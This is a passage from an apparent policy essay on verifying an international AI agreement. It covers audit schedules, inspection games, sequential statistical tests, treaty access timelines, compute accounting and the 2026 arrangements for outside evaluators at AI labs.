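Other triggers are easy to avoid. In the Senate's version of the Illinois law, each developer describes in its own framework how it decides whether a model has changed enough to require a new report. If a developer set the threshold at a 20% improvement per update, five updates of 15% each would double the model's performance without triggering a report. Measuring from the last audited version would prevent this, because the second update would bring the total improvement to 32%.

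The best argument for a fixed review date is that the review happens even if no one notices or agrees that something has changed. Inspectors can also plan their staffing around it, although they may want to randomize the exact day. The natural compromise is to combine a fixed date with reviews triggered by changes. The EU code does this for safety frameworks, which a company must reassess after 12 months, or sooner if it has reason to think they no longer work.

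An agreement could make a finding expire after a 20% improvement or after four months, whichever comes first. If a company builds a much stronger model in the second month, the improvement triggers a new test, whereas the date alone would have left the old finding in force for two more months. If the company denies that the improvement reached 20%, the dispute can delay the test by at most two months, because the finding still expires at four months. If outsiders discover a better harness for an unchanged model, the improvement triggers a new test only if the agreement counts improvements made by anyone, but the four-month limit applies either way.

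The latest date loses much of its value if the inspected party can waive it. The EU code lets a company skip the six-monthly report if the model's capabilities and tools haven't changed, which may reopen the argument the date was supposed to settle. A strict date takes a lot of inspectors' time, though. With a 90-day audit window and a four-month limit, they would be working three months out of every four.

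The combination does not stop a secret training run, because whoever is cheating will not report the trigger, and 100,000 chips can finish 10²⁶ FLOP in about one of the four months. To stop such a run, inspectors need to check at intervals shorter than the time it takes to finish, however recent their last finding is.

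## Known schedules, surprise visits and stopping early

Frequent checks catch a violation only if the inspected party can't fit it between them. In its definition of conversion time, which Cochran quotes, the IAEA assumes that a state plans a diversion for "minimal risk of discovery". A state planning a forbidden training run would presumably take as much care, starting by scheduling the run around known inspection dates.

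### Inspection games

An inspection game is a mathematical model of this contest. The inspector has too few visits to be present all the time and chooses when to use them. The violator chooses when to break the rules, and each allows for what the other is likely to do. According to *Inspection Games over Time* (Avenhaus and Krieger, 2020), Melvin Dresher's 1962 game was probably the first in the open literature, and he suggested using it to verify a nuclear test ban. In his game, the inspector spreads a fixed number of visits over a larger number of periods. The violator can count the visits and violates the rules in at most one period. The violation is caught if the inspector visits in that period and succeeds otherwise.

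Suppose inspectors have three visits in twelve months, and a violation takes one month and leaves no trace. If the inspectors announce the dates, the violator picks one of the other nine months and goes undetected. If they draw the three months at random and keep them secret, there is a 3/12, or 25%, chance that a visit falls in the month the violator has picked.

The 25% chance of being caught applies to a violator who picks the month in advance. A violator who waits until after the third visit can act without risk. When inspectors draw the months at random, the third visit comes before December in three years out of four. In the remaining years this violator does nothing, and so never gets caught.

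Inspectors can respond by holding visits back. The formulas in *Recursive Inspection Games* (von Stengel, 2014) show that how much they should hold back depends on the penalty. If the penalty for getting caught equals the gain from success, inspectors should visit in the first month with 22% probability instead of 25%, and a patient violator finds a free month 55% of the time instead of 75%. If the penalty is ten times the gain, the two figures fall to 9% and 5%. Dean expected Washington to hold back in the same way if it had only three test-ban inspections a year.

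The inspectors could also decide at random each month whether to visit, with a 25% chance of a visit. They would still average three visits a year, but the violator could never know that the visits were over. The inspectors' workload would be unpredictable, however, with no visits in about 3% of years and six or more in about 5%. An agreement that caps the number of visits rules out this method.

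Inspectors can make their method public. *Inspection Games* (Avenhaus, von Stengel and Zamir, 1995) applies the idea of "leadership", in which the inspector announces a strategy and commits to it. The inspector reveals the odds of a visit but not the dates. In von Stengel's version of the game, the inspected party then obeys the rules as long as any visits remain.

The chance of detection needed to deter a violation depends on the stakes. In the basic model in *Applications of Inspection Games* (Avenhaus, 2004), a state gains *G* from an undetected violation and loses *L* if inspectors catch it. It obeys the rules only if the detection probability exceeds *G*/(*G* + *L*). A 25% chance therefore deters a state only if the penalty is more than three times the gain. Such a penalty would be hard to impose if the gain is a decisive lead in AI.

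Surprise also has practical limits. Avenhaus and Krieger note that inspectors may be unable to get into a plant at, for example, 2:17 a.m. on a Sunday. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes copying the "challenge inspections" of the Chemical Weapons Convention, which a member state can request at short notice when it suspects a violation. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) considers periodic and surprise visits to data centers feasible today, but labor-intensive and unable to provide continuous monitoring. Even a few hours' notice may be too much, because an operator can stop a training job and move its files before the inspectors arrive.

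### Evidence that outlasts the violation

Random visits are more likely to catch a violation that leaves evidence behind. Suppose the evidence lasts six months, counting the month of the violation. Of the 220 ways to choose three months out of twelve, only 20 put all three visits outside a given six-month span, so three random visits catch the violation with a probability of 200/220, or about 91%. Without lasting evidence, inspectors would need 11 visits a year to do as well, so preserving records for six months improves detection about as much as adding eight visits.

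The table compares random visits with known visits at the end of every fourth month, for a violator who picks the best available month. It assumes that auditors always recognize evidence still present when they visit.

| Months the evidence lasts | Known visits every four months | Three random visits |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 25% |
| 2 | 0% | 45% |
| 4 | 100% | 75% |
| 6 | 100% | 91% |

When evidence lasts at least as long as the gap between visits, a known schedule catches more violations than a random one, because random visits sometimes bunch together and leave a long gap. Surprise matters most when evidence disappears quickly. If inspectors recognize the evidence only half the time, three random visits catch 59% of violations whose evidence lasts six months and 12.5% of those whose evidence lasts one month.

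The figures for random visits also assume that the six months all fall within the year. A violator who waits until December faces only that month's 25% chance if the inspections then end. Inspectors therefore need the right to examine records after the period they cover has ended.

Known dates are safe only if the violator can't destroy the evidence before the visit. For AI work, the hashes in Cankaya's design should ensure this. Cankaya describes the principle as "capture everything, challenge and audit random samples after". Inspectors can arrive on a known date because the company can't predict which records they will pick. They can also recheck old records with newer software, and a cheat would have to guess what that software will be able to recognize. This works as long as the company has to keep the data. If it may delete everything after a week, a visit every four months falls in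 the top row of the table again.

Even when evidence of a violation lasts, keeping an inspection date secret can lead to earlier discovery. Avenhaus describes a plant that gets a thorough inspection at the end of each year and one extra visit during it. If inspections are error-free and the violator can see the extra visit happen, inspectors do best to visit in the middle of the year, and a violation goes undiscovered for six months. If the violator can't observe the visit, inspectors can choose its date at random from roughly the first seven and a half months, with later dates more likely, which reduces the expected delay to 4.4 months.

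That gain helps only if the violation takes long enough. Avenhaus and Krieger distinguish between detecting a violation as early as possible and detecting it within some critical time. For a forbidden training run, the critical time is how long the run takes to finish. Cutting the average delay from 6 months to 4.4 might be enough to catch a five-month run before it finishes, but it does not help against a nine-day run.

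### The cost of looking again

Meters, cameras and taps produce new evidence every day, and inspectors who suspect something will want to test it daily. Each test adds another chance of a false alarm, which is why inspectors running twelve monthly tests at a 5% false-alarm rate had a 46% chance of accusing the honest plutonium plant at least once.

Retesting a growing body of evidence raises the rate of false accusations more slowly, because each test shares most of its data with the last. But inspectors who keep testing indefinitely at the same threshold will almost certainly accuse an honest party eventually. *Time-uniform central limit theory and asymptotic confidence sequences* (2021) explains that an ordinary confidence interval is valid only for a sample size chosen before seeing any data. Checking the data to decide when to stop is a well-known form of "p-hacking", which means working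 on data until they give the desired result. Cankaya expects an agreement would collapse quickly if one side treated every technical fault as deliberate cheating.

Inspectors can limit the overall risk of a false alarm by dividing the false-alarm allowance among the planned tests. If each of twelve monthly tests gets a twelfth of 5%, or about 0.42%, the chance of any false alarm in the year is at most 5%, even if the tests are not independent. For normally distributed errors, this raises the alarm threshold from 1.645 standard errors to 2.64, so each test misses some violations that it would have caught at the lower threshold.

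The tests needn't get equal shares of the false-alarm allowance. If the first eleven get 0.1% each and the last gets 3.9%, an early alarm requires a discrepancy of 3.1 standard errors, but the threshold for the final test is only 1.76, so the year-end test loses little sensitivity. Medical researchers use such plans to stop a trial early if a treatment works unexpectedly well. Before they see the evidence, inspectors have to fix either the number of tests or a rule for how fast to use up the allowance.

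The allowance also shouldn't be too small. In Avenhaus's model with false alarms, a state benefits from cheating if the false-alarm rate is below a certain level, because a test that almost never flags an honest state also misses too many dishonest ones. The inspector does best to announce that level and stick to it.

### Wald's two lines

A sequential test examines evidence as it arrives. In *Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses*, Wald (1945) defined it as a rule that makes one of three decisions after every observation: accept the hypothesis, reject it, or make another observation. His sequential probability ratio test keeps a running total of the evidence:

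Evidence sum = sum over all observations of ln(probability of the observation if there is a violation ÷ its probability if there is none)

Inspectors raise an alarm when the sum reaches the upper line, and clear the inspected party when it falls to the lower one:

Upper line = ln(detection probability ÷ false-alarm rate)

Lower line = ln((1 − detection probability) ÷ (1 − false-alarm rate))

With a 95% detection probability and a 5% false-alarm rate, the stopping lines are at +2.94 and −2.94, so testing stops once the evidence has multiplied or divided the odds of a violation by 19.

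Suppose, using invented numbers, that 1% of an honest company's reruns fail by accident, while a company that falsifies its records fails 5% of them. Each failure then adds ln(5%/1%), or 1.61, to the sum, and each pass subtracts 0.041. The inspectors can clear a company after 72 passes in a row, and each failure raises the number of passes required by 39. Two failures within the first eight reruns trigger an alarm.

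A fixed test with the same two error rates would take 181 reruns and raise an alarm at five failures. Wald's test takes about 110 on average if the company is honest and 80 if it isn't. *Hypothesis testing with e-values* (2024) makes a similar comparison for detecting a biased coin. The best fixed test needs 280 tosses, while a cautious version of Wald's needs about 138 on average if the coin is fair. *The relative efficiency of sequential tests* (2026) calculates that Wald's test reduces the average sample by 36% to 75% when evidence accumulates continuously with normally distributed noise. The reduction grows as the required error rates get stricter, which suits an agreement that requires high confidence.

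Wald proved that no other test with error rates as low needs fewer observations on average, provided one of the two possibilities specified beforehand is true. Inspectors therefore have to know how often reruns fail at an honest company and at a dishonest one. They can estimate the first rate from trials of the equipment, but the second is harder to estimate because the dishonest company chooses it. In the coin example, the average rises from 138 tosses to 235 if the coin is less biased than the test was designed for. In the rerun example, if a company fails about 2.5% of its reruns, the sum tends toward neither line, and the audit can run longer than the fixed test.

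### Intervals that stay valid

Inspectors who don't want to specify a dishonest company's failure rate can use a confidence sequence, which is a series of confidence intervals that is valid over an unlimited time (Howard, Ramdas and colleagues, *Time-uniform, nonparametric, nonasymptotic confidence sequences*, 2018). If inspectors publish a new ordinary 95% interval for the company's failure rate every evening, each interval has a 5% chance of missing the true rate, and the chance that at least one misses it grows over time. With a 95% confidence sequence, the chance that any of the intervals ever misses it is at most 5%. An analyst can therefore stop whenever the data look convincing without losing control of the error rate (*Confidence Horizons*, 2026).

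The ranges have to be wider to allow for this. In one standard construction for normally distributed data, the range is about 1.5 times as wide as an ordinary confidence interval, even at the sample size the designer tuned it for. Inspectors would need about 2.4 times as much data to get the same precision.

A confidence sequence also needs assumptions about the data, such as known limits on how large or small each observation can be. Passes and failures meet this condition because every result is a zero or a one. Estimates of unexplained computation meet it only if inspectors can defend a maximum error. Approximate versions need weaker assumptions, but their guarantee holds only as the sample grows large. *Improving Wald's (approximate) sequential probability ratio test by avoiding overshoot* (2024) cites versions developed for election audits and for sampling without repetition from a finite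 list. A chip inventory is one such list.

Simple cases don't need these precautions. If inspectors will certify a model only after it fails a dangerous task 300 times in a row, and a single success ends the test, they can check the results after every attempt. The rule of three still holds because there is only one way to pass. The precautions become necessary when inspectors can continue after a success in the hope that later failures will outweigh it.

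### Sequential tests in nuclear accounting

Nuclear accountants faced this problem when they started closing material balances every few days or weeks instead of once a year, a practice called near-real-time accountancy. In *Sequential Tests for Near-Real-Time Accounting*, Cobb (1981) considered sequential tests particularly well suited to such data. Beedgen's *Present and Future Aspects of PROSA* describes a German program that applied three statistical tests to a series of balances at a false-alarm rate the user chose.

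Wald's lower line is of limited use in a plant that keeps running, because a clean record through June doesn't rule out a theft in July. Accountants can instead use a cumulative sum, or cusum. Each month they add the material unaccounted for, minus a small allowance, to a running total. If the total drops below zero, they reset it to zero so that years of good results can't offset a theft that starts later. If it rises above a set limit, they raise an alarm.

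Suppose a thief removes one standard error's worth of plutonium every month, the accountants subtract an allowance of half a standard error each month, and the alarm limit is four standard errors. If the errors are independent and normally distributed, a plant with no theft has a false alarm about once in 28 years, and the cusum detects the thief after about eight months on average. Separate monthly tests with equally rare false alarms would take about 25 months. The advantage depends on independent errors, so a cusum can't correct for a badly calibrated meter or, in a compute balance, a misjudged efficiency.

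No single test procedure is best for detecting every kind of theft. *Sequential test procedures for near-real-time accountancy* concludes that inspectors can't maximize both the sensitivity and the timeliness of detection, so it compares tests by their average detection times for particular loss patterns. *Revisiting Statistical Aspects of Nuclear Material Accounting* (2013) contrasts "period-driven" testing, in which decisions are made at fixed dates, with "data-driven" testing, in which new data lead to either an alarm or continued testing. It finds the data-driven approach appropriate for frequent balances. Nuclear inspectorates have therefore been able to choose between fixed dates and stopping rules for decades, at least for material they can measure.

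### A date, a stopping rule or both

Stopping an audit once the evidence is sufficient frees inspectors for harder cases and shortens the time an honest company has outsiders in its data center. Inspectors can also raise an alarm sooner, perhaps while a training run can still be stopped.

However, a sequential test without an end date lets either side prolong the audit. The test protects the inspected party from a false alarm, but inspectors could still stay for two years. A cheating party can also keep its violations small enough that the cumulative evidence stays between the test's two thresholds. A fixed end date prevents both kinds of delay, but it may keep inspectors at work for weeks after the answer is clear, or force them to stop a week before it would be.

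An agreement can combine the two by setting a maximum length and letting inspectors stop earlier under a rule chosen in advance. The easiest version is curtailment, which means stopping as soon as the remaining observations can't change the result. In the 181-rerun test, a company fails at its fifth failed rerun, so inspectors can stop there. A company that fails 5% of its reruns reaches that point after about 100 reruns on average, and one that fails 20% reaches it after about 25. The result is always the same as in the full test, so the error rates don't change. Curtailment barely shortens the test for an honest company, because inspectors can't rule out a fifth failure until they have seen 177 passes.

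Inspectors can clear honest companies sooner by using two stopping lines and a cap on the test's length. They have to account for the cap when they calculate the lines, because forcing a decision at the end changes the error rates. The capped test need not run longer than a fixed test. *Exact sequential single-arm trial design with curtailment for binary endpoint* (2023) presents a medical trial design whose maximum sample size is no larger than that of the fixed design it is compared with.

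Stopping an audit early to clear a company is riskier than stopping early to raise an alarm. If the claim covers the 90 days of the audit, a company cleared on day 30 has 60 days left to cheat. Inspectors can stop as soon as the evidence is strong enough if the claim covers a past period, such as last spring, and they sample from all of it. An agreement could therefore allow alarms at any time but clearance only for periods that have already ended.

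All these rules need a statistical model of the evidence. Inspectors have one for chip counts and reruns, and a rougher one for the compute balance. They don't have one for hidden data centers, because the coverage is unknown, or for capability tests, because someone may still find a better elicitation method. If inspectors made up the missing probabilities, the evidence sum would still reach one of the stopping thresholds, but the stated error rates would be meaningless.

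For these two claims, inspectors can still stop early if they find the data center or if the model completes the attack. If they find nothing, they have no formula for deciding when they have looked long enough. The search then ends on a date the negotiators picked, and the agreement has to specify what follows an inconclusive result.

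## Rules that make a time-limited audit credible

A fixed closing date gives the inspected party a reason to delay. Suppose a 90-day audit of 100,000 chips starts when the inspectors arrive, and the company keeps them out of the building for the first 60 days. At 100 checks a day, they can make 3,000 checks instead of 9,000, and the smallest shortfall they can detect with 95% probability rises from 32 chips to 99. The audit still ends on time, and the inspectors can report that nothing was missing. An agreement therefore has to specify when the clock starts and what happens if time runs out before the inspectors have made enough checks.

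### When the clock starts

After a member of the Chemical Weapons Convention requests a challenge inspection, the treaty's Executive Council, a committee of member states, can stop it only by a three-quarters vote within 12 hours. The *Annex on Implementation and Verification*, on the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site, sets the later deadlines. For a site the state has not declared, they are:

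| Step | Deadline |
|---|---|
| State learns which site inspectors want to see | 12 hours before they reach the country |
| State starts recording vehicles that leave the site | 12 hours after they arrive |
| Inspectors reach the edge of the site | 36 hours after they arrive |
| Inspectors get access inside | 108 hours after they arrive |
| Inspection ends | After 84 hours, unless the state agrees to more |
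| Inspectors submit a preliminary report | 72 hours after they return to their office |

The 108 hours allow 36 for travel and up to 72 for arguing about the site's boundary. If the 84 hours of inspection also ran from arrival, a state could lawfully use them all up before letting inspectors in, so the two periods have to be timed separately. Inspectors who are close to an answer when the 84 hours end need that state's permission to continue.

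The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran allowed more time. After the IAEA requested access to an undeclared site, the matter could go to a Joint Commission of the deal's parties, which had to vote within 21 days of the request. Iran then had three days to carry out the decision, according to Iran Watch's *How Will Inspections Work in Iran under the Nuclear Deal?* Before requesting access, the IAEA had to explain its concerns and ask Iran for clarification. A letter in The Washington Times (2015) pointed out that this step had no time limit, so the 24 days might start months late.

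Under the nuclear test-ban treaty, the Executive Council decides on each inspection request (CTBTO, 2023). If the council can't agree, the inspection doesn't go ahead, whereas a chemical weapons inspection would.

Both the chemical and the Iranian timetables would be slow for AI. The chemical treaty allows five days from the 12 hours' notice to the deadline for granting access. In that time, 100,000 chips at the speed assumed earlier could perform 1.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP, about four times what DeepSeek-R1 required. In the Iranian timetable's 24 days, they could perform 8.3 × 10²⁵. An operator can also delete a training job's files in minutes, whereas specks of uranium may survive a delay of weeks.

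The duty to preserve evidence should start when the audit notice is given, before the parties negotiate access. The Chemical Weapons Convention's vehicle logs are an early example of such a rule. A data center's equivalent is to record outgoing network traffic and forbid deletion. The convention also exempts departing staff and their private cars from inspection, which at a data center would let someone leave with a model's weights on a drive.

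The audit window could start when inspectors get access and pause whenever they lose it. On its own, this rule would let a cheating party postpone the finding forever. A second clock that runs only during refusals can prevent that. After, say, 72 hours of refusals in total, the inspectorate would report the refusal as its finding, and under the agreement, the audit would count as having run out of time.

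### When time runs out

An audit can end without reaching its confidence target even if everyone cooperates. Negotiators then have four main options, and each changes who benefits from delay.

| Default | Who gains from delay |
|---|---|
| Permit the activity | The inspected party, which can withhold records until the date passes |
| Restrict it | The inspected party's rivals, because its chips stand idle |
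| Extend the audit once | The inspected party, if it can finish a violation in the extra time |
| Respond in steps | Neither side gains much, unless a violation needs only a few days |

A US executive order of June 2026 comes close to the first. It lets federal agencies examine the most advanced models for up to a month before release (Newsday, 2026). An earlier draft asked for 90 days, according to Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026). Developers take part voluntarily, so a company can presumably release its model after a month even if the agencies still have doubts. The standard the agencies apply was also secret in September, when Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) asked the White House to publish it.

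MIRI's draft treaty takes the second option. *Article VII*, on the website If Anyone Builds It, requires owners to power off their chips if the inspectorate judges that its methods can't provide sufficient assurance about how the chips are used. Inspectors then keep verifying that the chips are off. This gives the inspected party a strong reason to help improve the methods, but even an honest party loses the use of its chips if the methods are inadequate. If 100,000 chips cost $30,000 each and last five years, each idle day wastes about $1.6 million of hardware.

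An extension makes sense only if more time would bring more evidence. Another 90 days of chip checks would reduce the smallest detectable shortfall from 32 chips to 16, but searching for longer adds nothing if the methods can't reach the hiding place. Inspectors who ask for an extension should therefore have to say what evidence they expect to collect.

*Qué debe incluir un canal de seguridad en materia de IA*, by Lee and Hedlin, describes a Chinese framework that shows how to respond in steps. The framework, developed under the names Z.ai and Concordia, sorts models into three zones. Developers can release green models completely. They release yellow models in stages, or run them only on their own servers while the weights are assessed. They hold back red models pending review. An inconclusive audit could automatically put a model in the yellow zone. The company would keep some income and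 could still withdraw the model if the next test went badly, which it could not do after publishing the weights.

### Who judges an anomaly

If the compute balance at a site has been off by 1% for three months, somebody has to decide whether inspectors misjudged the company's efficiency or the company is hiding a training run.

The chemical treaty separates fact-finding from judgment. Inspectors report what they found and how much access and cooperation they received, and the Executive Council reviews the report. No citizen of the accusing or the accused state can serve on the team, though the accusing state may send an observer. The inspected state sees a draft and can ask the inspectorate to remove confidential material unrelated to chemical weapons, but the inspectorate decides whether to do so.

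The Iran nuclear deal put politicians in charge of disputes over access. According to NIAC's *Verification Under the Iran Deal*, the Joint Commission had eight members, including Iran, and the United States and Europe could outvote the other three if they voted together. Such a body can reach a decision quickly, but the losing side can easily call the decision political.

A government may also not want to make an accusation. Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari observe in *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?* that states have tended not to request challenge inspections when a great power backs the suspected violator. They propose that anomalies in computing data should trigger an inspection automatically. Governments would then not have to make the accusation themselves, provided they had agreed on the threshold and its false-alarm rate beforehand. People would still have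 to interpret what the inspectors found.

The same criticism applies to Plan A, despite its meters and mutual inspections. The plan's appendix on failures describes regulators who defer to the companies they oversee, and officials who underestimate a risk because they want their own project to succeed. In these scenarios the instruments work, but people dismiss the warnings. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, adds that both governments would still have to trust the initial declarations, the inspectors, the standards of evidence and the bodies that settle disputes. He notes that Plan A's team estimates a roughly 48% chance of the deal collapsing or becoming seriously impaired within ten years.

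Accurate findings don't guarantee a peaceful response either. While bombs were falling on Iran, Brundage wrote in *Iran and the opportunities and limits of an “IAEA for AI”* that hardly anyone doubted the IAEA's main conclusions about the country. The United States and Israel apparently disagreed about whether Iran had decided to build a weapon, which is harder for inspectors to establish than how much uranium it has enriched.

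An agreement can't remove this kind of judgment, but it can make it harder to dismiss an alarm quietly. It could require whoever closes an anomaly to sign a written reason. If a panel decides, it could publish its vote and any minority opinion on the same day as the finding. A dissenter who can't reveal the evidence could still state the disagreement, for instance that two of five members put the chance of a hidden run above 10%. In its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, METR tries to mark each conclusion that depends on nonpublic evidence, and a treaty panel could do the same.

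### Living beside the factory

Thirty American inspectors lived next to a Soviet missile factory in Votkinsk for thirteen years and watched every truck that left. Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah. The IAEA, by contrast, carries out about 3,000 verification activities a year at more than 1,300 facilities, or a little over two per facility on average, and relies on cameras and seals in between.

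Andersson Sundén and colleagues analyzed 99 compliance mechanisms in 33 arms-control agreements from 1959 to 2015. In treaties between two states, the parties inspect each other 95% of the time and use an institution's inspectors 4.9% of the time. Treaties with many members use an institution's inspectors 47.4% of the time. Institutional inspectors also use remote monitoring at eight to nine times the rate of states that inspect each other. Andersson Sundén and colleagues conclude from this that an AI treaty should rely mainly on continuous monitoring of computing, with on-site inspections as a backstop.

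The data show which methods negotiators chose, which is weaker evidence than how many violations each method caught. They also apply less well to a US–China agreement than to a global one, since two states could post inspectors at each other's data centers, as the United States and the Soviet Union did at missile plants in Votkinsk and Utah. The better argument for continuous monitoring is speed, because even thorough twice-yearly inspections can't interrupt a 29-day training run that starts and finishes between them.

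Article VII requires continuous verification of all chip use at declared sites. Methods may include resident inspectors, cameras, power and network measurements, and reruns at the inspectorate's own facility. A technical secretariat can update this list without amending the treaty. Scher and colleagues would also forbid anyone to keep more than 16 H100-equivalents together outside a monitored site. At the speed assumed here, 16 such chips would need about five years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP, the draft's upper limit for a training run.

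Visits remain necessary because someone has to check that the meters work and inspect areas that no camera covers. Good staff will be hard to find. Andersson Sundén and colleagues estimate that nuclear and chemical inspectors earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers in frontier AI may earn $500,000 to $3 million.

### More assurance, fewer secrets

Continuous monitoring also exposes more of what the inspected state wants to hide. Daley, in War on the Rocks, starts from Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman's argument that arms control is so rare because the access that shows a state is complying can also show its enemy where it is vulnerable. The problem is worst where permitted and forbidden work happen in the same building. Missile silos are easy to recognize from outside, but a fermenter may produce beer, vaccines or biological weapons. AI data centers fall somewhere between the two,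 because they are large and visible but the same chips may serve customers in the morning and an intelligence agency in the afternoon.

A rival might use a series of harmless-looking totals to work out how often a laboratory runs experiments or how reliable a country's computers are. It could combine the totals with satellite images and job advertisements, and keep the data until better AI can extract more. Daley's main point is that better analysis reveals more violations but also more secrets, which makes states less willing to share the data.

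He therefore wants "filterability", meaning the technology separates evidence of compliance from everything else, and the inspected party can check what inspectors collected, kept and passed on. He considers it still conjecture whether this can work against a determined state.

The chemical treaty has a low-tech version called managed access. A state may cover equipment, log off computers, or limit sample analysis to checking for listed chemicals. It must then make every reasonable effort to show by other means that whatever it withheld is unrelated to the suspected violation. Inspectors may not keep irrelevant material, which partly addresses the worry about stored data.

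For AI, the isolated computers in Cankaya's design would normally reveal only that a rerun passed, and zero-knowledge proofs would hide even the model. A weekly pass-or-fail result gives a rival 52 yes-or-no answers a year, far less information than a daily record of power use. These methods answer much of Daley's objection as long as the checks pass. When a check fails, inspectors need details to find out why, which gives a rival that wants to see more a reason to treat every fault as suspicious. Negotiators could cap the number of detailed investigations, but they would probably haggle over the cap, as Washington and Moscow did over whether to allow three inspections or seven.

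### What companies promised in 2026

No treaty of this kind exists, but in the autumn of 2026 AI companies accepted closer outside scrutiny. Companies that signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence in September pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators, according to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). Lee and Hedlin point out that the accord doesn't require companies to notify regulators of problems or set deadlines for reporting them. They add that the main federal body for testing AI has a budget of $15 million a year, about a sixth of its British counterpart's.

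Anthropic went furthest, announcing in October that it had started giving METR "employee-like access". NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* reports that six METR staff have office space, company hardware and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk teams. Customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture remain off limits. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings but can require narrowly defined redactions, which METR may question publicly. That right matters because Anthropic cut a lot of useful evidence from METR's report on the company's rate of progress.

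OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had also promised employee-like access. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on November 16, names four partners: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Their access is narrower than he promised. Transluce says in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that its access is not comparable to an employee's. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety group Nightingale, says in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), a republished NPR story, that no assessor can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and that only two of the four seem able to talk to employees. OpenAI replied that embedded assessments have no established standards yet and that it expects to deepen the assessments.

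| Arrangement | Duration | Access | What readers learn about certainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House Accord | No reporting deadlines | Independent auditors or evaluators | No required level reported |
| METR at Anthropic | Latest audit: August 12 to October 29 | Employee-like, with exceptions | Limits of the work; disputed redactions |
| Apollo at OpenAI | Four months | Selected models, records and staff | Questions it couldn't assess |
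| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks from early December | A handful of models and selected tests | Requests refused, and the effect on its conclusions |

None of these arrangements appears to set a numerical confidence target, or to delay a release if the assessors run out of time. The time limits also favor the company. Transluce can ask for more access during its six weeks, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it, and the published terms don't pause the six weeks while it decides. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a longer stay, but under terms quoted by Mowshowitz (2026) in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Apollo can't publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say that it declined. Mowshowitz is glad that OpenAI did this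 voluntarily, but thinks it falls short of Altman's pledge.

He is right about the pledge, but the right to publish refusals is still worth copying in a treaty, because it makes a refusal of access usable as evidence. Treaty inspectors would need more independence than these evaluators have, since OpenAI approves the individual Transluce staff who work there and both companies choose their evaluators. Lee and Hedlin propose that an industry body or a government agency choose and pay the auditors.

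### One agreement, three cases

An agreement could combine these rules by setting a separate time limit for each claim. The example below uses invented numbers for a state with one declared site of 100,000 chips.

| Claim | Requirement | If the evidence falls short |
|---|---|---|
| Declared chips | A 30-day count every six months, with a 95% chance of detecting 100 missing chips | Extend once by 15 days, then treat as missing every chip the checks can't exclude |
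| Chip use | Continuous metering and weekly reruns; seven days to explain an alarm | Isolate the affected chips until someone explains it |
| Hidden compute | A published range every three months, with sources and dissent | No pass mark |
| Capabilities | A 30-day test of each new checkpoint before release; findings expire after four months or a 20% improvement | Extend once by 30 days; until the model passes, the company may run it only on its own servers |

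Inspectors get access within 24 hours of arriving, and the audit window pauses while the state refuses access. After 72 hours of refusals, they report that the state has blocked the audit.

In this example, an honest operator keeps inspectors out of a room with military work for two days during the first count while its staff cover the screens. The clock stops for those two days, so the count ends on day 32 instead of day 30. Inspectors find all 2,950 chips in the sample. In week ten, a rerun fails. Inspectors isolate 5,000 chips, repeat the check and trace the fault to a broken processor after six days. The company loses 720,000 chip-hours, less than 0.1% of its yearly total.

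The inspectorate also reports that between 0.2% and 1.5% of the state's chips may be at undeclared locations. This finding doesn't count as a breach, since even full compliance can't reduce the figure to zero. The state can narrow the range by opening more sales records. The state's rival combines the range with the rival's own starting estimate and decides whether to stay in the agreement.

Another state passes the count and then slowly diverts chips, moving 20 a week to a secret site. By the next count, 22 weeks later, 440 are missing. Inspectors who check 100 chips a day have a 95% chance of finding a gap within a week. If the secret site used every chip as soon as it arrived, it could have performed about 1.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP by then. That is less than a third of what R1 required, but it would exceed the limit in MIRI's draft.

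A more careful state leaves the chips in place and spends 1% of their hours on a hidden run. Inspectors find nothing wrong in the count or the reruns, and the run is no larger than the error in the compute balance, so the state can perform 1.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP a year without raising an alarm. A clean report would be misleading unless it stated that hidden work within that error could have gone undetected. If the governments care about runs of 10²⁵ FLOP, they need either a better efficiency estimate or slow connections between groups of chips before they sign.

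Suppose a company's best model passes an audit in January because the whole 95% interval for its time horizon lies below the eight-hour limit. The finding is due to expire in May, but in March the company finishes a successor that scores 30% higher. The January finding still covers the old model, but the company can no longer use it to claim that none of its models exceeds the limit.

Before release, the company hands over the successor with its own harness and settings. OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* recommends that evaluators disclose the harness and settings, along with the elicitation methods and resources they used. After 30 days, the inspectors estimate a time horizon of five hours, with an interval from 2 to 14 hours. They use their one extension to write more long tasks, while the company runs the model on its own servers. On day 60, the interval is 3 to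 9 hours.

The model hasn't passed, even though the best estimate is still below the limit. The inspectors report that the company has not proved its claim, not that the model is dangerous. The weights stay private. The company can submit a modified version, or the governments can vote to lift the restriction and publish their reasons.

If the company had used the successor only internally, there would have been no release to trigger a test. The inspectors would have had to notice the new model's training run in the chip-use records, where it should appear unless the company hid it in the unexplained 1%.
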